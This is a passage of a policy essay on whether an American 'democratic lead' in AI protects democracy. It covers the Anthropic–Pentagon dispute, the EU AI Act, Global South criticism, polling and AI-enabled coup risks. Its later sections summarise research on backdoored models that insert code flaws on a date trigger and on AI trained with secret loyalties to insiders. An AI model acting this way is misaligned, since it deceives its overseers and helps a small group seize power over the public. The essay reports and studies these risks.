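Defenders of democracy can find much to admire here. Anthropic publicly refused the president, and nobody was imprisoned for it. The company sued the government during a war and won in one court. Dozens of researchers at OpenAI and Google signed a brief supporting their competitor (Protect Democracy, *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach*, 2026). Former judges, retired officers, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians also backed the company in briefs, and only one of the outside briefs listed in the D.C. Circuit's opinion supported the government. Support crossed party lines too. Writing for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Calvert treated Lin's ruling as a warning to officials who make flimsy security allegations against businesses (*Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National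 Security Claims*, 2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), but the company survived and listed its shares in November.

The case looks much weaker as an example of a limit on the state. The Pentagon wanted AI without Anthropic's restrictions, and within months it had several other suppliers. Neither court had to decide whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, because the lawsuits were about how officials treated a contractor. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would leave the government free to do both with another company's model, within the law and that company's contract. Protect Democracy, an American campaign group, argues that company limits are essential because effective legal checks are missing. That is a reasonable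 argument for defending Anthropic, but in making it the group also admits that a private contract was setting limits in place of a statute.

A company's refusal to supply AI restrains a government only if the government cannot easily buy a similar model elsewhere. The United States has several companies with models near the frontier, so one refusal does little. If one company were far ahead, its refusal could matter a great deal, but an unelected company would then decide what the military may do, which is what Hegseth objected to. Congress could avoid both problems by writing limits that apply to every supplier.

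### A Chinese company in the same position

A Chinese AI company would have far fewer options. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Companies can sue government agencies over some administrative decisions, but not over acts of state in national defence, and the Communist Party controls the courts. The company also could not count on newspapers to print its side.

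Chinese companies sometimes resist the state quietly. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and Tencent, two of the country's largest technology companies, had refused to give customers' loan data to a state-backed credit agency. Open criticism is more dangerous. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, attacked financial regulators in a speech. Days later, the authorities stopped the share sale of his finance company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, and Ma disappeared from public view for nearly three months. In 2021 Ant began sharing its consumer credit data with the central bank.

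Trump's threats against Anthropic resemble Beijing's treatment of Ma in that both governments used their power over business to punish a critic. Unlike Ma, Anthropic kept criticising the government, found allies and persuaded a judge to overturn much of the punishment. This supports premise 5 as far as residents are concerned, because journalists and campaigners can use the same freedoms to contest other abuses. The case is less reassuring for someone whose data the government has already bought.

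### What the AI Act leaves out

The European Union instead wrote rules for AI before most of the abuses had happened. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses and imposes duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight on "high-risk" systems, including many used in policing, asylum and border control. But it exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. As Constantin points out, a European company in Anthropic's position would have to rely on its contract, with no regulator to appeal to.

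The exclusion reflects the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. Their intelligence agencies are still subject to other laws, and people can take a government to the European Court of Human Rights, as they did over GCHQ's interception. The Act applies if police start using a military system to investigate ordinary crime.

The rules for police are stricter, but they have many exceptions. The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except in three situations:

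- to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- to find suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder

A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. A member state must also pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. These are meaningful limits, especially compared with Britain, where police scan crowds without a specific law on facial recognition. But the Act has looser rules for searching recorded footage, so police can often identify the same people afterwards.

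Other bans also permit some uses of AI by the state. Employers and schools generally cannot use AI to infer people's emotions, but this ban does not cover police or border guards. Police cannot use AI to predict from a profile or personality traits alone whether someone will commit a crime, but they can use it to support an assessment already based on facts linking the person to a crime.

Migrants get even less protection. Police, asylum and border authorities register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU's database that the public cannot see. Normally two people must confirm a match from a high-risk identification system before anyone acts on it, but governments can waive this requirement for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate. The EU's own large migration and border databases have until the end of 2030 to comply. Most of the people who depend on these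 safeguards cannot vote in European elections, so politicians would lose few votes by weakening the safeguards.

Many of the safeguards have also been delayed. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, arguing that technical standards were not ready and that simpler rules would help European companies compete. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties until December 2027 for systems in areas such as policing and migration. The delay did not suspend the bans, which had taken effect in February 2025.

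### Does the Act protect rights?

In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) dispute the common view that European AI law rests on fundamental rights. They argue that the EU uses the language of rights to justify rules whose real purpose is to manage risk, balance interests and keep institutions stable. They trace this approach to Europe's history, in which rival states needed ways to live together. They compare European and American rules on data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, employment and misinformation, but do not claim that the American approach is better. They argue that Europe's rules should be judged by their results, and that other democracies should not copy them just because they mention rights.

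The Act's exceptions fit this account well. A rule that stops an employer from reading a worker's emotions but lets a border guard read an asylum seeker's looks like a compromise between competing interests. But the account contrasts protecting rights with balancing interests too sharply. European human rights law has long allowed governments to limit privacy when necessary and proportionate, so some balancing is part of how courts protect the right. Lawmakers' motives also matter less to a passer-by than whether the police needed a judge's approval to scan her face. Mei and Sag's five areas do not include policing, migration or defence, where the state's own interests are strongest, so their comparison provides little direct evidence of how well Europe restrains its governments.

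In one respect, the AI Act is still better evidence for democratic restraint than the Pentagon dispute, because it binds every supplier and European police cannot escape its bans by finding a more willing company. But European governments exempted their armies and intelligence agencies, and then postponed many of the duties on police, partly so that European companies could compete. An AI race would add to the pressure for such exemptions and delays.

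## How does the contrast look from the rest of the world?

Most people are neither American nor Chinese and will have no vote on how either country uses a lead in AI. Critics in the Global South, a loose name for the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries, often argue that "democracy" describes how powerful states treat their own citizens, while everyone else experiences those states through loans, jobs, armies and sanctions. This criticism of premise 3 covers what democracies do in peacetime as well as their history of wars and coups.

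### Debt and sanctions

Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence in 1957, argued in *Neo-Colonialism* (1965) that a former colony is independent only in theory if outsiders direct its economy. Lenders can do that without sending troops. In the 1980s and 1990s, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank required indebted countries to cut public spending and sell state companies in return for loans. The IMF's most important decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States holds over 16%, so it can block them on its own. Voters in a borrowing country such as Zambia can remove their own government but have no say in how the United States uses this veto.

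Sanctions can also kill people who have no say in them. In 2025 Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot compared death rates in 152 countries over 50 years. They estimated that sanctions without United Nations (UN) backing cause about 564,000 deaths a year. The figure is uncertain because it is hard to separate the harm done by sanctions from the harm done by the governments they target.

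Some of the same criticism applies to China. It is now the largest government lender to developing countries and keeps many of its loan contracts secret. Many Uyghurs and Tibetans also call its rule over them colonial. Nkrumah's own record was poor too. He turned Ghana into a one-party state in 1964, a year before his book appeared.

### Data colonialism

European empires took land and minerals as if they were free, and the profits helped to pay for industrial capitalism. In *Making data colonialism liveable*, the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias (2019) argue that technology companies now take data from people's lives in the same way. In their account, companies record what people do, treat the records as a raw material that is "just there", and build services that people can hardly avoid. Habit and law then make the arrangement seem normal. Couldry and Mejias expect it to become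 as ordinary as working for wages and to make a new stage of capitalism possible.

They say they use "colonialism" to refer to its long-term function, which was to take resources and make the taking seem normal, and not as a metaphor. They accept that its methods and intensity have changed. They think deleting an app does little good because the whole economy is coming to depend on data. They welcome the European Union's 2018 data protection law as a challenge to the industry, but point out that it relies on individual consent. Consent offers little protection when a company can combine many sets of records and infer things that nobody agreed to reveal.

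The claim is hard to accept literally, because farmers who lost land to a colonial power could no longer grow food on it, while people whose phones record their movements can still move. Companies also collect data in Chicago and London, so the theory does not describe a simple division between rich and poor countries. It matters to the democratic-lead argument because Couldry and Mejias name Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent alongside Google and Facebook. If they are right, users can't infer much from a company's home country about whether it will take their data fairly. That weakens the case for American AI without helping the case for Chinese AI.

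### Labelling text in Nairobi

Data work is a more concrete example. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* on Kenyans who had helped to make ChatGPT safer. OpenAI needed hand-labelled examples of toxic text to train a filter to recognise it. In late 2021 it signed contracts worth about $200,000 with Sama, an American company that employed workers in Nairobi. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.

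About three dozen people did the work. Employees told Perrigo they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some describing child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in detail. Sama put the number at 70. All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. They also said the counselling was unhelpful, and that pressure to work faster made it hard to attend. Sama replied that counsellors were available at any time and that the $12.50 also had to cover its other costs. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for managing pay and mental health. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

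The pay was low but not unusual for Nairobi, where the minimum wage for a receptionist was $1.52 an hour. The psychological harm is the more serious complaint. Altman has promised that a democratic lead would spread the benefits of AI. In this case, users around the world got a less offensive chatbot, while Kenyans who had no influence over American labour law bore some of the harm involved in making it.

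Kenyan institutions have offered some protection. In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that former Facebook moderators, who had also worked through Sama, could sue Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya. Conditions are not obviously better at Chinese companies. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) reports that data labellers work in similarly insecure conditions in the American and Chinese AI industries.

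### Do other countries have to choose a side?

Aditya Vashistha, who leads the Cornell Global AI Initiative, objected in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (*TIME*, November 2026) that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. His objection would hold even if the United States behaved well, because people can object to having no say in a decision even when they like the result. Advocates of a democratic lead should find this hard to dismiss, since it is also the basic argument for democracy at home.

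Eric Schmidt, a leading advocate of American leadership who chaired the NSCAI, now describes the contest in similar terms. In October 2026 he wrote in *Foreign Affairs*, with the historian Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen of the Oxford Internet Institute, that the United States and China are building two AI empires. According to a Chinese translation, Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), they argue that control of models, chips and capital lets both countries make others dependent on them, even without alliances or coercion. The translation's editors object that calling China an empire reflects Western bias, but they do not raise the same objection about the United States.

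The article by He and Heeks appeared in 2025 in an Oxford journal, *St Antony's International Review* (STAIR). It reviews 62 academic publications, along with major policy documents, that refer to an "AI cold war". Supporters of the phrase mostly stress that AI has military as well as civilian uses. Critics make three main objections:

- The phrase exaggerates China's abilities.
- It helps technology companies and defence contractors to win public money and avoid regulation.
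- It encourages militarisation, hostility towards researchers of Chinese origin and neglect of safety.

The first objection has aged badly, since it relies partly on counts of leading models from before DeepSeek's success in 2025.

Critics also fear that other countries will have to "choose sides" and damage their relations with one of the two powers. So far many have avoided this. He and Heeks cite research on Southeast Asian governments, which hedged to different degrees when they decided whether to let Huawei supply their 5G networks. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) seeks cooperation on AI with both Washington and Beijing. Even Japan and South Korea, which rely on American troops for their defence, have been reluctant to fully back American export controls. Hedging is harder with advanced chips. The Emirati company G42, for example, had to remove Chinese equipment before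 Microsoft would invest.

The review found little research on how governments in the Global South see the supposed cold war, an important gap that it acknowledges. Much of the literature that defends these countries therefore does not report what their governments think. The review's search terms also favoured people who use the phrase "AI cold war", which the advocates discussed earlier mostly avoid.

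### How people rate the two powers

Opinion surveys show what the public in these countries thinks, at least in broad terms. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, interviewed 42,151 people in 36 countries and territories between February and May 2026. It asked whether they had a favourable opinion of each power. Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S*, report the results, of which these are a selection:

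| Country | Favourable to the US | Favourable to China |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 15% | 90% |
| Indonesia | 29% | 72% |
| Mexico | 40% | 59% |
| South Africa | 35% | 52% |
| Kenya | 63% | 76% |
| Germany | 27% | 33% |
| Brazil | 47% | 46% |
| Philippines | 56% | 40% |
| India | 45% | 23% |
| Japan | 50% | 11% |

China came out ahead in 25 of the 36 places and the United States in six, according to Michigan Public (2026). China's lead is new. In the 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58% to 36%, while China's rose from 32% to 46%. Yanzhong Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concludes in *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability. What Happened?* that the change is due more to a decline in America's favourability than to a surge in China's.

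The table does not show a Global South united against the United States. Most Kenyans like both the United States and China. India, Japan and the Philippines, which all have territorial disputes with China, prefer the United States. People seem to judge a great power partly by whether it threatens them, as Nathan Robinson thinks they should.

Two of Pew's other questions come closer to the critics' argument. When Pew asked whether each government respects the personal freedoms of its own people, a median of 39% across the 36 countries said that the American government does and 26% that the Chinese government does. When it asked whether each country interferes in the affairs of others, a median of 75% across 17 middle-income countries said that the United States does so a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 45% for China. Many people outside the two countries therefore seem to accept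 that Americans are freer than Chinese people, but still regard the United States as the more intrusive power. The gap on personal freedoms is shrinking, however, and it has reversed in Mexico, where 20% say that the United States respects its people's freedoms and 35% say that China does.

A second survey, the Democracy Perception Index, had a similar result. In the 2026 edition, the United States scored −16, Russia −11 and China +7, where each score is the percentage of people with a positive view of the country minus the percentage with a negative one. Pollsters questioned 94,146 people in 98 countries in March and April, but the ratings of other countries are based on about 46,600 people in 85 of those countries, as Calero (2026) reported for Reuters. The Alliance of Democracies Foundation, which a former head of NATO founded to promote democracy, commissions the survey every year, so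 the survey is unlikely to favour China.

*Global democracy perception of US collapses* (Aris, 2026) reports that Europeans rated the United States at −35 and China at −14. Sub-Saharan Africa was the only region with a positive view of the United States, at +4. China had positive ratings there, in the Asia-Pacific, and in the Middle East and North Africa. However, on China's dispute with Taiwan, respondents in 41 countries agreed more with Taiwan, and those in 38 agreed more with China. More than two-thirds of people worldwide said it was very important for their country to have democracy.

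### Why popularity is not a rights record

A favourable opinion of a country can reflect cheap phones, a new railway or anger at another country. Both surveys took place during or just after the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, which probably lowered the American ratings. China's popularity rose over three years while its human rights record did not improve. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: China* (2026) finds that several hundred thousand Uyghurs are still unjustly imprisoned. People in Jakarta may never have heard of them, or may care more about Gaza.

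People can also misjudge their own governments. In the Democracy Perception Index, citizens rate how democratic their own country is, and China scores well above France. The commentator Arnaud Bertrand, whom Aris quotes, argues that fear doesn't explain this, since Russians and Belarusians rate their governments poorly. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that Chinese respondents are lying, but they could be sincere and misinformed. Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, notes that favourable answers may reflect what state-controlled media tell people. The index's publishers also warn against using it in place of expert assessments of rights.

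The surveys are still useful evidence about legitimacy. If a coalition of democracies says it should lead for the good of the world, it matters whether people around the world want it to.

### Who speaks for the Global South?

Many of the governments that reject the contrast between democracy and autocracy are themselves repressive. In December 2026 the United States and several other countries criticised China's human rights record at the UN. China replied with a joint statement that it said had the support of 88 other countries. According to Xinhua's *China refutes U.S. accusations on human rights* (2026), the statement opposed interference in other countries' affairs "under the pretext of human rights". China's UN mission added that its accusers had taken part in the slave trade and still suffered from police brutality and racial discrimination. The signatories of a similar letter defending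 China's Xinjiang policy in 2019 included North Korea, Egypt, and two countries that are now among Washington's closest AI partners, Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

Governments that demand non-interference are protecting themselves, but their people may want something else. The Wire's *India Remains an Electoral Autocracy, Slips Five Places on Liberal Democracy Index* reports that, by V-Dem's count, 74% of the world's population lives in autocracies, including India, Indonesia and Pakistan.

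For more than 20 years, Beijing has also answered the US State Department's annual human rights reports with official reports on American abuses. *The Report on Human Rights Violations in the United States in 2024* (2025), from China's State Council Information Office, argues that money controls American politics and that parties put their own interests above voters' rights. Three days later, Black Agenda Report, an American left-wing site, reprinted the text as an exposure of American hypocrisy. A 2012 Iranian law requires the country's foreign ministry to produce a similar report every year.

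Accusations from Beijing can still be accurate, but critics do not need to rely on them. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: United States* (2026) accuses the Trump administration of "blatant disregard for human rights", and the organisation criticises China just as bluntly.

Dissidents in the Global South have often asked democracies to put more pressure on the governments they oppose. From 1959 the African National Congress urged other countries to boycott apartheid South Africa, and in 1986 the US Congress imposed sanctions over President Reagan's veto. These activists saw sanctions as a form of solidarity. But democracies are unreliable allies. María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader, dedicated her 2025 Nobel Peace Prize partly to Trump. After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Trump chose to work with Maduro's vice president instead of Machado.

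### What the critics want instead

Few of these critics would prefer a Chinese lead. Most want other countries to have more power over AI, and they disagree about how to get it.

Some favour a new form of non-alignment, after the movement of states that refused to join either side in the Cold War. He and Heeks describe regional efforts such as the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, a Latin American declaration the same year, and language models for Southeast Asian and African languages. These projects give countries more choice but not full independence, since many of the models are adapted from open ones made by companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba. Fortune (2026) published a proposal for medium-sized powers to bargain together, using advantages such as Saudi energy and Indian engineers. That might increase their influence, including that of Saudi Arabia, which is an absolute monarchy.

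Others want shared institutions. NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that middle powers in Europe, Asia and elsewhere must now build international safety rules themselves. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge studied 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including NATO, ASEAN and the African Union, and found shared priorities where it had expected the rivalry to have split them. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI, which China supported, and a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries, which the United States supported. Neither is binding, and agreeing on principles is easier than giving up control of a model.

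In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue open to every state. The Trump administration said it rejected centralised international control of AI, while China proposed a world AI organisation headquartered in Shanghai. If the United States stays out of the shared institutions that emerge, China may have more influence over them.

A body in which each state has one vote would also give many of those votes to autocrats. Electing its members directly would avoid this. Democracy Without Borders' *Global public opinion on a world parliament* (2026) reports a survey of 101 countries in which 40% supported a citizen-elected world parliament and 27% opposed it. But such a parliament is unlikely to exist before the most advanced AI does.

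A coalition of democracies could meet part of the demand much sooner by giving its partners a vote on how it uses AI. Altman's 2024 article asked for a role for the Global South in setting international norms. Amodei's entente strategy offers other countries the benefits of AI in exchange for their support, but the coalition's leaders could withdraw those benefits at any time, and its partners would have no formal way to stop them.

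## Would a democracy that won the race remain one?

Premise 4 of the democratic-lead argument is that the democracies that lead in AI will stay democracies. The recent fall in American democracy scores shows that a leading democracy can weaken even before winning the race, but not what a government would do with AI far stronger than anything its courts or voters could use against it. No government has been in that position, so predictions have to rely on older cases that only partly fit.

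Past cases mostly support the premise that a democracy that won would remain one. During the Second World War, Britain postponed its general election for five years and detained some people without trial. It held the election two months after Germany surrendered, and voters removed Winston Churchill. The United States kept its elections and courts when it won the same war and when it later outlasted the Soviet Union. But these governments needed millions of soldiers and factory workers, both to win and afterwards, and advanced AI could end that dependence.

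### Why governments have needed people's cooperation

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both fear that AI will remove this check.

In South Korea, for example, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some commanders did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers out, and 190 members got inside and voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who did their duties half-heartedly. Robots built to obey the president would have followed the orders to remove the lawmakers.

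Oil offers some evidence about what happens when rulers no longer need taxpayers. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, perhaps because their rulers could pay for an army and public services without taxes. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no such effect using data that covered a longer period. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and has remained one. Money that does not come from taxpayers therefore seems more likely to help an existing autocrat than to destroy a healthy democracy.

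This is mildly reassuring about AI, but oil revenue replaces only taxes. Norway's government still needs people to staff its ministries and army. AI might replace officials, soldiers and much of the workforce within a few years, which no country has experienced.

### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the most direct attack on premise 4. They accept, as advocates of a race do, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. They argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is self-defeating. A rival that expected to lose might attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. The developers might lose control of what they built. Even if neither happened, the winning country might lose its democracy.

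They reach this last conclusion in four steps:

1. AI that can defeat any foreign army also gives the people who control it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country.
2. Very few people would control it, such as the leaders of one company or project, or part of the national security establishment.
3. Voters, judges and soldiers could no longer stop this group, so a coup would be much easier, and democracy would survive only if the group chose to preserve it.
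4. A race makes this worse, because the project has to be fast and secret, which leaves no time for public debate or proper oversight.

Katzke and Futerman agree with the advocates that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance, provided the United States stays liberal and democratic. To keep it so, they propose AI that puts constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. They doubt anyone could work out how to do this during a race. They also suspect that no institution could limit so much power. If so, the best available outcome would be "enlightened despotism".

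The first step works only if the AI can do the jobs of police officers, officials and political strategists, because military strength alone is not enough. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, but can't use nuclear weapons to run the country. Superintelligence could do these jobs by definition, so the step is reasonable in that case, but it is much weaker for AI that is merely very good at war.

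The original Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, supports the fourth step. Congress paid most of its roughly $2 billion cost without knowing what the money was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. However, Congress took back control in 1946 by putting atomic energy under a civilian commission. The bomb gave the project's leaders no means of preventing this. Superintelligence might give its controllers one, so oversight that arrives afterwards could be too late.

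Superintelligence would concentrate power even if China did not exist. The race makes this more dangerous by adding haste and secrecy, but a slower project would be safer only if people used the extra time to build checks on it.

### Would the United States gain by holding back?

If a race is this dangerous, both countries would do better to hold back. Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a trust dilemma, a situation in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

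Suppose one government thinks there is a probability *p* that the other will hold back. Its expected score is 10*p* if it holds back too, and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it races. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9. With these scores, a government needs only modest confidence that its rival will hold back, so even inspections that are far from perfect could work. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could detect a superintelligence project fairly easily, because it would need enormous data centres.

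The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the low score for winning alone. A government that expects victory to bring something like Amodei's "eternal 1991" might value winning alone at 12 points instead of 2. Racing would then be its better choice whatever the other side did. Premise 4 therefore affects whether an agreement could last, because a government that expects its democracy to survive victory has more reason to race.

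### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, describe how a small group could use AI to take power. The group could be a head of state who removes the remaining checks on the office, military officers, or the leaders of an AI company. They identify three routes and propose safeguards against each:

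| Route | How it could work | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | A president replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only the president | Require government AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Let no one person control enough military AI to stage one |
| Secret loyalty | Insiders at a company train AI that seems neutral but serves them, and it passes this loyalty to the AI it helps to build | Let independent experts inspect models and training. Tighten security inside the company |
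| Exclusive access | The leaders of a project keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it for strategy, hacking or weapons design | Publish what models can do. Share access among several branches of government and outside groups |

The evidence for these routes is uneven. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic led by Evan Hubinger trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this hidden behaviour. That makes secret loyalties more plausible, though a model that responds to a date is much simpler than one that plots for its owner. Companies already sometimes give their strongest models only to selected partners, which is a mild form of exclusive access. They can have good reasons, such as keeping hacking tools away from criminals. The first route is still a projection, because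 no government has an AI workforce that could replace its army.

Some of these safeguards are harder to adopt during a race. Every judge, legislator or outside inspector who gets access is one more person from whom China could steal secrets. Merging the top companies into one national project might widen the lead over China, but it would remove the rivalry that now keeps any one company's leaders from having far better AI than everyone else in the country.

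Davidson and his colleagues argue that even powerful people should want these protections while nobody knows who will control the strongest AI, since anyone could end up on the losing side. That reason weakens once one group pulls ahead. The Pentagon's demand for AI without company limits suggests that the current administration already sees such restrictions more as an obstacle than a protection.

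### Giving up regulation to win

The race may also weaken checks on power long before anyone builds superintelligence. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race and can repair the damage afterwards. He thinks its promises of a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater national security are false.

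He doubts that a lead would last, citing a measured performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also disputes that deregulation would speed up innovation, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors. This argument is less certain because much of the research concerns pollution rules, and its findings may not apply well to AI. He argues that deregulation also weakens security by making it easier for hostile groups to use AI for propaganda or biological weapons.

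Abiri finds a similar pattern in China. In 2023 Beijing dropped a licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI, partly to help Chinese companies, though it kept the censorship rules. Each government can then cite the other's leniency to justify its own.

He writes more about security than democracy, but the two overlap because privacy laws, competition laws and safety rules also limit what governments and large companies can do to people. If lawmakers weaken them for the sake of the race, the winner starts out with fewer checks on its power.

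### How companies used fear of China

Companies have cited China against such laws for years. *US-China AI Race* (2023), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, gives several early examples. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to Congress in 2018, his notes for questions about splitting up the company included the argument that "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that a set of antitrust bills threatened national security. Former defence officials made a similar argument in a letter to Congress, and Politico found that all 12 signatories had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race in opposing a federal privacy bill, which might have reduced the amount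 of personal data that brokers can sell to the government.

Part of this case was wrong about China. Facebook's Sheryl Sandberg warned in 2019 that Chinese companies were "not going to be broken up". But as the AI Now Institute points out, Beijing later took tough antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent. It also passed data protection laws.

The argument later moved on to AI itself. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 Andreessen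 Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they think help China. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data.

Companies have also used the race to ask for public support. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes their shift from fighting regulation to seeking subsidies and other government help.

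These records are good evidence that companies used the argument, but not of how often it worked. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but the reason he gave was that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses. A year later he signed a milder transparency law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to beat China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. American legislators can therefore resist the argument, at least when voters and state governments object strongly enough.

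Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China are sincere. Its main funder has close links with Anthropic, which uses the race to argue for stricter export controls. AI companies can therefore use fear of China to argue for rules as well as against them, and they mostly favour rules that restrict others.

### The China Initiative

The race can also harm people whom the government suspects of helping the other side. In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic spying and trade secret theft. It shows how the same rivalry has already harmed people inside the United States, though the campaign was not specifically about AI.

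The government faced a real problem with Chinese economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Information About the Department of Justice's China Initiative* (2021) states that about 80% of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. That figure counts accusations, but some of them were well founded. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology from an American company.

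Many other cases had little to do with spying. In December 2021 reporters at *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases against 148 people, about 130 of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", which usually meant a scientist had not fully disclosed ties to China. About three-quarters of the defendants had not been convicted, partly because many of them were outside the United States.

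Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was one of the 148. Prosecutors accused him of hiding ties to China in grant applications. *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu, 2024) recounts that a court dismissed all the charges in January 2022, a year after his arrest. The government had asked for the dismissal after learning that the grant agency had not required him to disclose those ties. Chen said, "In the end, you're treated like a spy."

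The focus on people of Chinese descent began before 2018. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a study in the *Cardozo Law Review*, used names to classify people charged under the Economic Espionage Act. The proportion with Chinese names rose from 17% in 1997–2009 to 52% afterwards. Chinese spying may have increased too, so the rise does not prove bias, but prosecutors find more cases where they look hardest.

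*Caught in the crossfire*, by Xie, Lin and colleagues, used the addresses on scientific papers to track where researchers worked, and found a steady increase in the number returning to China. Departures of China-born scientists rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left moved to China, according to a summary by Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent, 61% had considered leaving the United States and 45% were avoiding federal grant applications. *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023) reports that 72% felt unsafe.

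The survey may overrepresent worried scientists, who had more reason to answer. The pandemic and better jobs in China probably caused some of the departures. Even so, the 45% who avoided grants were reacting to a specific risk, since many of the prosecutions had been about grant forms. The campaign also worked against its own purpose by frightening some scientists into moving to China, the country's rival in the technology race.

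The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022, citing "perceptions" that it unfairly painted people of Chinese origin as disloyal (Physics World, *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*). Universities, civil rights groups and journalists had campaigned against it for much of its three years, so democratic pressure worked faster here than against most of the surveillance programmes described earlier. But the change may not have lasted. Immigration lawyers and activists say the Trump administration has again increased its targeting of Chinese researchers (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, agrees but notes that most of the new investigations have not led to charges (Samson, 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*).

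### Can rivalry improve a democracy?

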